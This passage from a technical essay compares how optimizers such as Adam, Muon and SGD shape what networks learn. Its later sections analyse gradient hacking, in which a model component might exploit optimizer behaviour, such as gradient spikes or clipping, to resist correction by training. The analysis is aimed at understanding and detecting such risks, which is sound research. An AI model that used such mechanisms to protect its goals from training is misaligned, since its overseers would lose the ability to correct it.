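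Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, compared Muon with Adam on 3D shape recognition. Muon raised accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points across three architectures, and by 2.6 to 4.4 points on corrupted shapes. The results on molecular data were mixed. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also favors Muon. However, both papers compare Muon with Adam, and its clearest failures appear in comparisons with SGD.

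Shape classifiers trained with Muon generally had weights and activations of higher effective rank than those trained with Adam. Pascanu and colleagues found the opposite for activations under Shampoo, even though Shampoo and Muon take closely related steps. An optimizer's effect on rank therefore seems to depend on the task and the details of training. Other properties vary less with the optimizer. *TAPIOCA* (2026) found that small models had redundant layers under both Adam and Muon, although the optimizer affected which layers were redundant.

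### Rare words

Adam's advantage over gradient descent is unusually large on language models. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trace much of it to rare words. The $k$-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$ (Zipf's law), so the many rare words together make up a large share of the loss.

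Kunstner's 2026 talk *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law* illustrates the problem with a model that has one weight $w_k$ per word, an optimum at zero and a loss proportional to $\sum_k \pi_k w_k^2$, where $\pi_k$ is the word's frequency. With a suitable learning rate $\eta$, the two rules are

$$\text{gradient descent: } w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\,\pi_k w_k, \qquad \text{sign descent: } w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\operatorname{sign}(w_k).$$

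If gradient descent's learning rate is high enough to correct the most common word in one step, halving the error for the 1,000th most common word takes 693 steps. Sign descent reduces every word's error at the same speed, but then jumps back and forth around the optimum unless the learning rate falls.

Kunstner reports that, for a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one, the number of steps needed to remove a given fraction of the error grows in proportion to the vocabulary size $d$ under gradient descent and to $\sqrt d$ under sign descent. With 10,000 words, sign descent is about 100 times faster. Kunstner and colleagues found the same slow learning of rare classes in image classifiers and linear models when they gave the data a similar imbalance, so the effect isn't limited to text or transformers.

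Adam therefore gives the parts of a network that handle rare words more influence early in training, because they lower the loss on those words. Adam can also underestimate the rarest tokens when the gaps between their appearances are longer than its memory.

The rare-word explanation works best for the input and output layers, where each word has its own row or column of weights. Kunstner hypothesizes that gradients in the layers in between fall into clusters of very different sizes. It is not yet known whether that also explains Muon's success.

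### Consistent gradients

In the tests by Orvieto and Gower described earlier, sign descent fell slightly short of Adam even with momentum, closing 96 percent of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam, so equal steps are not all that matters. Limiting the overall length of SGD's gradients closed half of that gap. This change rescales the whole gradient at once, so much of SGD's disadvantage seems to come from occasional oversized gradients.

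Orvieto and Gower also found that Adam works almost as well as its best tuned version when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. This setting makes the remaining difference from sign descent easier to see. The average of the squared gradients is then the square of their average, $m^2$, plus their variance, $\sigma^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, Adam's step is

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+\sigma^2}} = -\eta\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/m^2}} .$$

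Under Adam, a parameter with the same gradient at every step moves by the full learning rate $\eta$. If its average gradient is 1 and the variance is 3, it moves by only $\eta/2$. Adam takes larger steps for components whose gradients are consistent from one minibatch to the next. A consistent gradient usually means the component is consistently useful, so this bias is still tied to the shared loss.

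### Progress outside the steepest directions

Momentum and adaptive scaling also shift movement away from the few most sharply curved directions. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) studied small classifiers whose gradients lay almost entirely in these directions. They set the number of sharp directions equal to the number of classes. The training loss stopped falling when they restricted SGD to these directions, but training worked as well as before when they removed them from each step.

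A long, narrow valley in the loss can explain this. For the loss $\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2)$, the gradient at $(0.01, 0.5)$ is $(10, 0.5)$. It points almost entirely across the valley, but most of the distance to the minimum is along it. Minibatch noise keeps pushing the parameters slightly up the steep sides, and gradient steps then mostly correct those small errors.

Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate for each group of directions. They divided the first-order decrease in loss from movement in those directions by the squared length of the gradient's component in them. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps of training a small transformer, with nominal learning rates of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

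| Optimizer | Sharp directions | All other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| With momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Momentum increases gradient descent's effective rate outside the sharp directions about eightfold, close to the tenfold increase expected at $\beta = 0.9$ if slopes were constant. Along the sharp directions, gradients often alternate in sign and cancel. Consistent with this, *BSFA* (2025) reports that changing the size of SGD's steps outside the sharp directions strongly affected training speed, but changing the size of its steps along them did not.

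Components that depend on gently curved directions should therefore develop faster under Adam or momentum. The averages in the table are positive, so this movement lowers the loss. The measurements don't identify which skills or circuits lie in those directions.

### Special coordinates in the residual stream

Adam can also affect individual coordinates of a network's internal activations. The residual stream of a transformer is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The layers do this through full matrices, so one could rotate the vector and adjust the matrices to compensate without changing the model's outputs. Individual coordinates should therefore have no special role, but in large trained transformers a few of them reach values up to 20 times larger than any others.

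Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of outliers in the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model. The outliers remained when they replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, which counted against rounding errors as the cause. When they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, the outliers disappeared from the stream and the loss was essentially the same. By elimination, they provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam's separate scaling of each parameter.

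Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested Adam on a 12-million-parameter language model. They measured excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and zero for a normal distribution. It rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under SGD with momentum. They trained both models to the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. It is still unclear how Adam's scaling produces the extreme values.

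If separate scaling is the cause, Muon and Shampoo shouldn't create such outliers by themselves, since both treat rotated copies of a network alike. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) also analyzes Shampoo on rotated training data, but that analysis tests symmetry and doesn't measure outliers. A model trained mainly with Muon could still develop outliers, because its embeddings usually train with AdamW and feed directly into the residual stream.

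### Favoring a component and harming the network

The evidence shows that optimizers favor some components over others. Gradient descent favors strong features, common words and components that start out large, so it is not a neutral baseline for measuring how much better a component does under Adam or Muon.

Showing that an optimizer favors one component does not show that the component gains at the network's expense. In the pixel experiment, Muon gave more weight to a pixel that predicted the correct digit in every training image, so relying on it lowered the training loss. This did harm only on new images unlike the training data, where the pixel could fail to predict the digit. The parts of a network that handle rare words also grow faster under Adam, and the loss falls faster as a result.

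The outlier coordinates are a harder case because models without them reach the same loss. Their growth may not have been needed to reduce the loss, but there is no sign that it increased the loss.

Comparing finished networks can't show whether a component gained influence while raising the loss overall, because it might have raised the loss at some stages of training and lowered it at others. A better test would follow one component throughout training and add up its contributions to the change in loss, as Lan and colleagues did for single parameters. If the component's influence grew even though its contributions raised the loss overall, researchers would then need to change the property they suspected of causing the growth and see whether the growth disappeared.

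## Could a component use the optimizer's behaviour to gain at the network's expense?

The most worrying way a component could gain at the network's expense is by steering training in its own favour. AI safety researchers call this gradient hacking, and it remains hypothetical. In Hubinger's version, a model performs badly if training alters its goals. This relies on the gradient alone, but a component might also exploit the difference between the gradient and the step the optimizer actually takes.

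### A goal protected by a check

According to *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, the intuition behind the hypothesis is that the loss depends on what a model computes, so a model could compute things in order to change the gradient that training follows. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* suggests that this picture is probably confused. It treats the loss as a function of the parameters with the training data built in, which a network can't reshape. At most, training could reach a point where the gradient happens to preserve some component.

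Attempts to construct an example have failed. Members of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried to build a gradient hacker by hand, but their *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A comment under *Gradient hacking* describes a handwritten-digit classifier trained to misread one digit as another while keeping the gradients on both digits at zero. Further training on correct labels still fixed the error, but this is weak evidence because the experimenter hadn't tried very hard to make the error persist.

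A small model shows why a protective check tends to wear away. Let $x$ be how far training has shifted the goal and $s$ the strength of the check, and suppose that nearby the loss is

$$L = -a x + \tfrac12 s x^2 .$$

The first term is the improvement from changing the goal, and the second is the penalty that the check imposes. The slope with respect to $s$ is $x^2/2$, which is never negative, so gradient descent weakens the check whenever the goal has moved at all. And the goal always moves a little, because $x$ settles near $a/s$, where the two terms balance. The strength $s$ then falls at the rate $a^2/(2s^2)$, and a check that starts at strength $s_0$ disappears after a time of about

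$$\frac{2 s_0^3}{3a^2} .$$

With $a = 1$ and $s_0 = 10$, the check lasts 667 units of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$. A check twice as strong lasts eight times as long, so a strong one could outlast a training run. But $s$ is also the curvature along $x$, and gradient descent becomes unstable once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$.

The check might instead ignore small changes and cause total failure beyond some threshold. Another comment under Hubinger's post objects that the gradient would then keep pushing the goal towards the threshold until a step of ordinary size crossed it. Hubinger accepts that gradient descent would probably remove the check once the model was failing, so the proposal depends on the model never reaching that point.

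### Five properties of gradient descent

Beren Millidge argued in Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) that gradient descent in its ideal form probably rules out gradient hackers altogether. (Conjecture is an AI safety company.) The argument rests on five properties:

| Property | What it prevents | Departures in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter changes at once, according to its own slope | Shielding part of a network | Blocked gradients, masked updates |
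| The step is the steepest one | Trading harm in one place for benefit in another | Adam, Muon, other preconditioners |
| No memory | Earning credit from earlier progress | Momentum, second-moment estimates |
| Only first derivatives matter | Deterring changes with a tripwire | Curvature-based preconditioners |
| Slopes describe only infinitesimal changes | Deterring changes with a nearby cliff | Steps of finite size |

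Suppose one component makes another part of the network produce wrong outputs. Gradient descent simultaneously changes the component, its inputs, its connections to the affected part, that part's internal structure, and the route from there to the network's output, all in the direction that reduces the damage. This argument assumes supervised training on randomly drawn examples. It doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs can influence the data it trains on next.

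The first property mostly holds in practice. Momentum, Adam and Muon all get their slopes from one backward pass through the network, although Muon mixes the slopes within a matrix. Exceptions are visible in the design, such as when a programmer blocks gradients through some connection. AdamW's weight decay can still shrink the weights of a component cut off in this way. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 23,000 steps.

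Momentum partly breaks the third property, because a parameter that lowered the loss earlier can keep moving after its slope reverses, even though this now raises the loss. This is a limited form of the credit that Millidge rules out. For heavy ball, the energy function guarantees that this increase can't exceed the amount by which the parameter has already lowered the loss. A parameter still can't raise the loss now in return for a larger reduction later, because momentum contains no information about future gradients.

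The fourth property, ignoring curvature, makes gradient descent immune to threats. Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, is not immune. In the model above, with $a = 1$, $s = 10$ and $x = 0.1$, one Newton step halves $x$ and strengthens the check, raising $s$ from 10 to 15, but it also raises the loss from −0.050 to −0.031. This happens because Newton's method moves toward a point of zero slope, which this model approaches only as the change to the goal shrinks to zero and the check becomes infinitely strong. Practical curvature-based methods such as K-FAC avoid this failure by using a positive definite matrix, which ensures that the loss falls.

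Finite steps, which depart from the fifth property, seem to work against a protected component. The gradient still doesn't indicate a cliff ahead, but a finite step can take the parameters over it, and very steep walls make training unstable.

### Trade between subnetworks

Modern optimizers most clearly lack the second property. Millidge contrasts gradient descent with weaker methods, such as genetic algorithms, that find only some direction in which the loss falls, and argues that the weaker methods allow "trade" between subnetworks. One subnetwork could raise the loss as long as another lowered it by more at the same time.

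An optimizer could propose small random changes, equally likely in every direction, and keep any that lower the loss. With the earlier gradient $g = (3, -1)$, about 10 percent of the accepted changes move the first parameter uphill and 40 percent move the second uphill. In a network of a million parameters with equally steep slopes, a typical accepted change moves 49.97 percent of the parameters uphill, and the downhill moves of the rest more than offset the effect on the loss.

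Yet this random search gives no parameter a lasting advantage. The average accepted change points exactly along $-g$, the direction of gradient descent, because harmful movements in opposite directions largely cancel. If the random changes have a covariance matrix $C$, their accepted average points along $-Cg$, which is a preconditioned gradient step. A component would therefore need some influence over which changes the optimizer proposes or accepts, because a descent method doesn't by itself let a component gain at the network's expense.

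The line between "steepest" and "merely descent" also depends on how one measures distance. By the theorem of Shoji and colleagues, any small step that lowers the loss is the steepest one under some metric, a rule for measuring distance. Their formula shows how distorted that metric has to be. If the step makes an angle $\psi$ with the negative gradient, the ratio between the metric's largest and smallest stretching factors is at least

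$$\frac{1+|\sin\psi|}{1-|\sin\psi|} .$$

For the earlier step that scaled $g$ by $(0.1, 1)$, the angle is 55 degrees and the minimum ratio is 9.98, close to the actual ratio of 10. At 89 degrees, the minimum ratio is about 13,000. The angle therefore measures how far a step departs from gradient descent.

A fixed rule for steepest descent under another norm doesn't let a component choose among acceptable directions. Adam and Muon each compute one step from the gradient and the optimizer's stored averages. A component can affect that step only through its gradients, and Adam cancels some of the obvious ways to do so. For instance, multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by 100 eventually has no effect on its steps.

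A component could still gain through the pattern of its gradients. As with the circuit spread over eleven parameters, sign descent can strengthen a circuit that raises the loss if most of its parameters have small slopes in its favor. This trades one direction off against another, even though each parameter moves downhill. To keep growing this way, the circuit would have to maintain the same lopsided pattern without help from any of the optimizers, while training moved each parameter towards removing its own slope.

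### Do better preconditioners remove slack?

Millidge also claims that better preconditioners make training safer, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. The argument is that they remove slack, the room a harmful component has to persist. Under gradient descent, a component in a very flat region changes slowly and might last for an entire run. A preconditioner speeds up changes there.

The model of the protected goal supports this when gradients are exact. At the start, the slope that weakens the check is 0.005. Gradient descent needs 667 units of time to remove the check, but sign descent needs only 10 because it lowers $s$ by $\eta$ at every step. Preconditioning can therefore permit some trade, because it turns the step away from the steepest direction, and also speed up correction where slopes are small.

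Minibatch noise can undo Adam's speed-up. If a parameter has an average slope of 0.005 and noise of standard deviation 1, then by the formula given earlier for equal momentum coefficients, Adam moves it by only about $0.005\eta$ per step, the same as gradient descent. Adam corrects a harmful parameter quickly if its gradient is consistent from batch to batch, however small the slope. While noise dominates, quadrupling the batch size halves the noise and so doubles the speed of correction.

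Gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients, is another loophole on Millidge's list. A component with very large weights might need many capped steps before it changed much. If a cap shrinks one parameter's gradients by the same factor at every step, Adam largely cancels the effect, so clipping would protect the component more under plain gradient descent. According to Conjecture's post, developers could detect this by looking for parameters whose gradients keep hitting the cap.

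A component would be harder to notice if it raised the loss on some examples and lowered it on others so that the updates cancelled within a minibatch. But random sampling keeps changing which examples appear together, so the updates cancel reliably only if the harms and benefits balance on average. Gradient descent then has no average slope to correct, and the component does no net first-order harm. The balance is slightly different under Adam, which gives large gradients less weight, as the Adam vector field describes.

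### Can one large gradient protect a parameter?

Adam's second-moment estimate offers a more specific kind of shelter. Suppose training is wearing away a harmful parameter with a steady gradient of 1, so $v = 1$. One minibatch then produces a gradient of 100. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the new estimate is

$$v = 0.999\times 1 + 0.001\times 100^2 = 10.999,$$

whose square root is 3.3. Later steps shrink by that factor until the estimate decays. A lower $\beta_2$ gives the large gradient more weight but forgets it sooner:

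| Effect of one gradient 100 times the usual size | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reduction in later steps | 3.3-fold | 22-fold |
| Half-life of the increase in $v$ | 690 steps | 14 steps |
| Total progress lost, in ordinary steps | about 1,540 | about 96 |
| Movement from the large gradient itself, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | $30\eta$ | $5.8\eta$ |

The third row comes from adding up the shortfall over all later steps. If $E$ is the initial increase in $v$, the total is approximately

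$$\frac{2}{1-\beta_2}\,\ln\frac{1+\sqrt{1+E}}{2} .$$

The table includes the last row because the large gradient also enters the momentum. If it points the same way as the steady gradient, it first advances the correction by 30 ordinary steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but the slowdown then delays it by far more. If it points the other way, the parameter first moves 30 steps in the wrong direction.

A single large gradient wouldn't protect a parameter from correction for long. But if a gradient of 100 arrived every thousand steps, with alternating signs, Adam at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ would correct the parameter about 3.2 times more slowly throughout training. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the slowdown would be only about 10 percent. Plain gradient descent wouldn't slow the correction at all, though each large gradient would move the parameter much further than under Adam.

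The steady gradient still pushes the harmful parameter down, only more slowly, and the large alternating gradients give it no average push either way. The delay can still matter because the definition of independent gain includes survival, and training may end before the correction is finished. But the same large denominator would slow a useful change to that parameter just as much.

In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found gradients up to 1,000 times the typical size during the first 1,000 training steps of language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. These spikes occurred in every type of layer, especially the normalization layers. In a simulation with a single spike, the momentum took about 50 steps to recover, while the effect on the second-moment estimate lasted more than 200 steps. Setting the spiked gradients to zero improved a 60-million-parameter model.

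The SPAM optimizer caps spiked gradients relative to $\sqrt{v}$ and periodically resets both of Adam's averages. It outperformed Adam across the paper's tests, so spikes seem to harm training overall. But the experiments measured the performance of whole models, so they don't show that a harmful component survived longer because its own gradients had spiked.

The second-moment estimate can also be too small, which makes the optimizer's steps too large. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) traced loss spikes to this problem in the layer that turns image patches into vectors, where the estimate was outdated and smaller than the current squared gradients.

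*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found the same pattern in a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each of seven loss spikes, the second-moment estimates for the embeddings and some attention weights shrank by a factor of about 0.999 per step, as they do when new gradients add almost nothing. Lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes less frequent in both studies. Producing almost no gradient therefore doesn't protect a component. After a long period of near-zero gradients at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the next gradient moves a parameter by about $32\eta$ in total, as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

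There is direct evidence that unusual gradients distort Adam's step sizes in trained networks, but no evidence that a harmful component grows by producing such gradients.

### Natural selection is preconditioned too

Gradient hacking might not require a component that plans, just as meiotic drive, the kind of biased inheritance that spreads the t-haplotype in mice, doesn't require a gene that plans. A circuit could persist simply because it was hard for training to change, perhaps because gradients didn't reach it or because disturbing it raised the loss.

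To judge the analogy, it helps to put selection and training into the same notation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both as

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi .$$

Here $f$ is a force towards better performance, the metric $M$ rescales and mixes that force, $b$ is a bias such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise that averages zero. For gradient descent, $f$ is the negative gradient. Adam adds a diagonal $M$ made from its scaling factors and a bias $b$ from past gradients.

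For natural selection, $\theta$ lists a population's average traits, such as height and weight. Each entry of $f$ measures how strongly fitness depends on one trait when the others stay the same, and $M$ is the covariance matrix of the traits. Selection is therefore preconditioned as well. The averages change quickly in directions where individuals vary a lot and can't change in directions where they don't vary.

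The earlier example of a preconditioner that mixes two parameters also applies to biology. Suppose two traits each have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, and selection favors the first with strength 1 and opposes the second with strength 0.5. The second trait still increases by 0.4, because individuals with more of the first trait tend to have more of the second. Mean fitness rises by 0.35. Biologists call this a correlated response to selection. It involves no conflict between genes, so a metric alone is not enough to produce selfish elements.

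Frank's equation is a way of sorting change into parts and can accommodate almost any learning rule, so the fact that Adam fits it proves little. The comparison is useful because it shows which part is responsible for conflict. When Frank extends the equation to groups, a second force appears. Leaving out bias and noise, it becomes

$$\Delta\bar\theta = M_B f_B + \operatorname{average}\big(M_g f_g\big),$$

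where $B$ refers to selection between groups and $g$ to selection within each group. If the groups are organisms and their members are competing gene copies, the two forces can point in opposite directions.

A driving gene shows how strong the second force can be. Suppose male carriers pass the gene to 95 percent of their offspring, while female carriers pass it to the normal 50 percent. When the gene is rare, its frequency is multiplied each generation by $1.45(1-c)$, where $c$ is the fraction of offspring that each carrier loses because of the gene. The gene can therefore spread even if carriers lose up to 31 percent of their offspring, which no choice of metric in the between-organism term could produce.

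### Separate routes of transmission

The extra force exists because genes aren't all inherited together. According to *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive*, conflict within an individual typically involves genetic elements with different patterns of inheritance. The paper groups the strategies of driving elements into three kinds: reducing the transmission of rivals, copying themselves more often than the rest of the genome, and moving preferentially into the cells that form the next generation.

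None of these strategies has an obvious counterpart inside one network. An optimizer carries every parameter into the next step exactly once, so parameters don't compete for places, and the next network isn't built from a subset of them. In organisms, sex makes conflict possible by allowing genes to separate from one another. Parameters are closer to the genes of an asexual lineage, which *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* describes as sharing one evolutionary fate with their host.

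Recombination, the shuffling of genes between chromosomes during sexual reproduction, has no direct counterpart in gradient descent either. In biology, it helps keep genes aligned with the organism because a gene isn't always inherited with the same other genes. This lets selection act on genes separately over many generations. The lack of recombination is less of a concern in networks because the backward pass already computes a separate slope for each parameter at every step.

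Many current models use different update rules for different parts, such as AdamW for embeddings and Muon for most other matrices. *Unholy marriages and eternal triangles* explains that sets of genes with different transmission rules can conflict because their fitness can be highest under different conditions. Different update rules don't create this conflict when gradients are exact, because each part comes to rest only where its slope on the shared loss is zero. Minibatch noise shifts Adam's resting points, however, so the embeddings and the other matrices could be pushed toward slightly different targets. This is the closest equivalent to the genetic conflict in ordinary training, but nobody has shown that a component gains from it.

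Copying could create a closer parallel with biology. Frank describes methods that train a population of networks and replace weak ones with clones of strong ones. Cloning a whole network keeps its parameters together, as asexual reproduction keeps genes together. If a method instead selected and copied individual modules from one network to another, a module might spread even if it harmed the networks that received it. A model can also influence later training outside the optimizer if its outputs enter the training data, as Millidge acknowledges.

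### Does noise shelter slightly harmful parts?

The strongest biological argument on the other side doesn't need a separate force that favors the harmful part over the whole so much as a limit on how well selection can detect harm. *Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 essay on what it calls coalitional Darwinism, starts from the randomness of reproduction. In a population of effective size $N_e$, selection can reliably act on a fitness difference $s$ only if

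$$|s|\,N_e \ge 1 .$$

Smaller differences disappear in chance variation. Now suppose a part gains $s$ in its competition with other parts while costing its host $rs$. The essay argues that the part can evolve and persist when

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{part}}} \le s \le \frac{1}{r\,N_{\text{host}}} ,$$

where $N_{\text{part}}$ and $N_{\text{host}}$ are the two effective population sizes. With 10,000 parts, 1,000 hosts and $r = 1$, the range runs from 0.0001 to 0.001. The gain is large enough for selection among the parts to favor it, but the cost is too small for selection among the hosts to remove it. The essay calls this room "selective slack" and expects some internal conflict to persist in any agent built from competing parts.

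Its author hopes to apply the idea to circuits in language models but leaves the mathematics of neural networks to later posts. According to a note, the analysis doesn't bear directly on gradient hacking or on mesa-optimizers (trained models that pursue their own goals).

Part of the threshold does carry over. When mutations are rare and reversible, the long-run frequency of a genotype with fitness $f$ is proportional to $e^{2N_e f}$, a result that *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* relates to temperature in physics. In an idealized model of stochastic gradient descent with constant noise, equally strong in every direction, the corresponding density is proportional to

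$$e^{-2L/(\eta\sigma^2)} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each parameter's minibatch gradient. The quantity $1/(\eta\sigma^2)$ therefore plays the role of $N_e$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ it equals 100, so differences in loss much below 0.01 hardly affect where the parameters spend their time. Larger batches and lower learning rates both sharpen the resolution. A typical schedule that cuts the learning rate a hundredfold is like enlarging the population a hundredfold before the end of the run, if the parameters have time to respond.

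The rest of the analogy is weaker. The lower limit in the essay's range assumes that parts compete in a population of their own, which gives the harmful part its advantage. Noise in a network gives harmful components no such advantage, because it can leave a parameter slightly too high or too low whether or not the error benefits a component.

The threshold also has a different cause. Over $t$ generations, selection changes a variant's frequency in proportion to $st$, while chance changes it in proportion to $\sqrt{t/N_e}$. Chance usually eliminates a variant or makes it universal within roughly $N_e$ generations, and comparing the two effects at that time gives the condition $sN_e \ge 1$. A network parameter normally doesn't become fixed in this way. Over $t$ steps, its slope moves it by $\eta g t$ and noise moves it by about $\eta\sigma\sqrt t$, so the effect of a constant slope exceeds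 that of the noise after about $(\sigma/g)^2$ steps. If the slope is one hundredth the size of the noise, this takes about 10,000 steps, which is well within many training runs.

A closer equivalent of extinction occurs when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights all reach zero. With common activation functions, all the neuron's gradients are then zero, so stochastic gradient descent can't move those weights away from zero. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found that noise can drive neurons into this state even when this raises the training loss.

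The cause is that the noise shrinks along with the weights. Suppose a weight is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability at each step. Its average grows by 5 percent per step, but one step of each kind leaves it at 90 percent of its starting value, so a typical weight shrinks towards zero. In the one-dimensional case, Chen and colleagues prove that zero attracts the weight when

$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0 ,$$

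where $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at zero and $D''(0)$ measures how quickly the noise grows away from zero. $D$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Even if the loss curves downwards away from zero, so that a larger weight would help, enough noise can pull the weight to zero.

Chen and colleagues also found vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained networks. Noise removes or merges neurons, including some that would have helped, which is the opposite of preserving harmful ones. Their theory covers stochastic gradient descent. Adam would probably weaken the effect, because its denominator shrinks along with the gradients, so its steps don't shrink in proportion to the weight.
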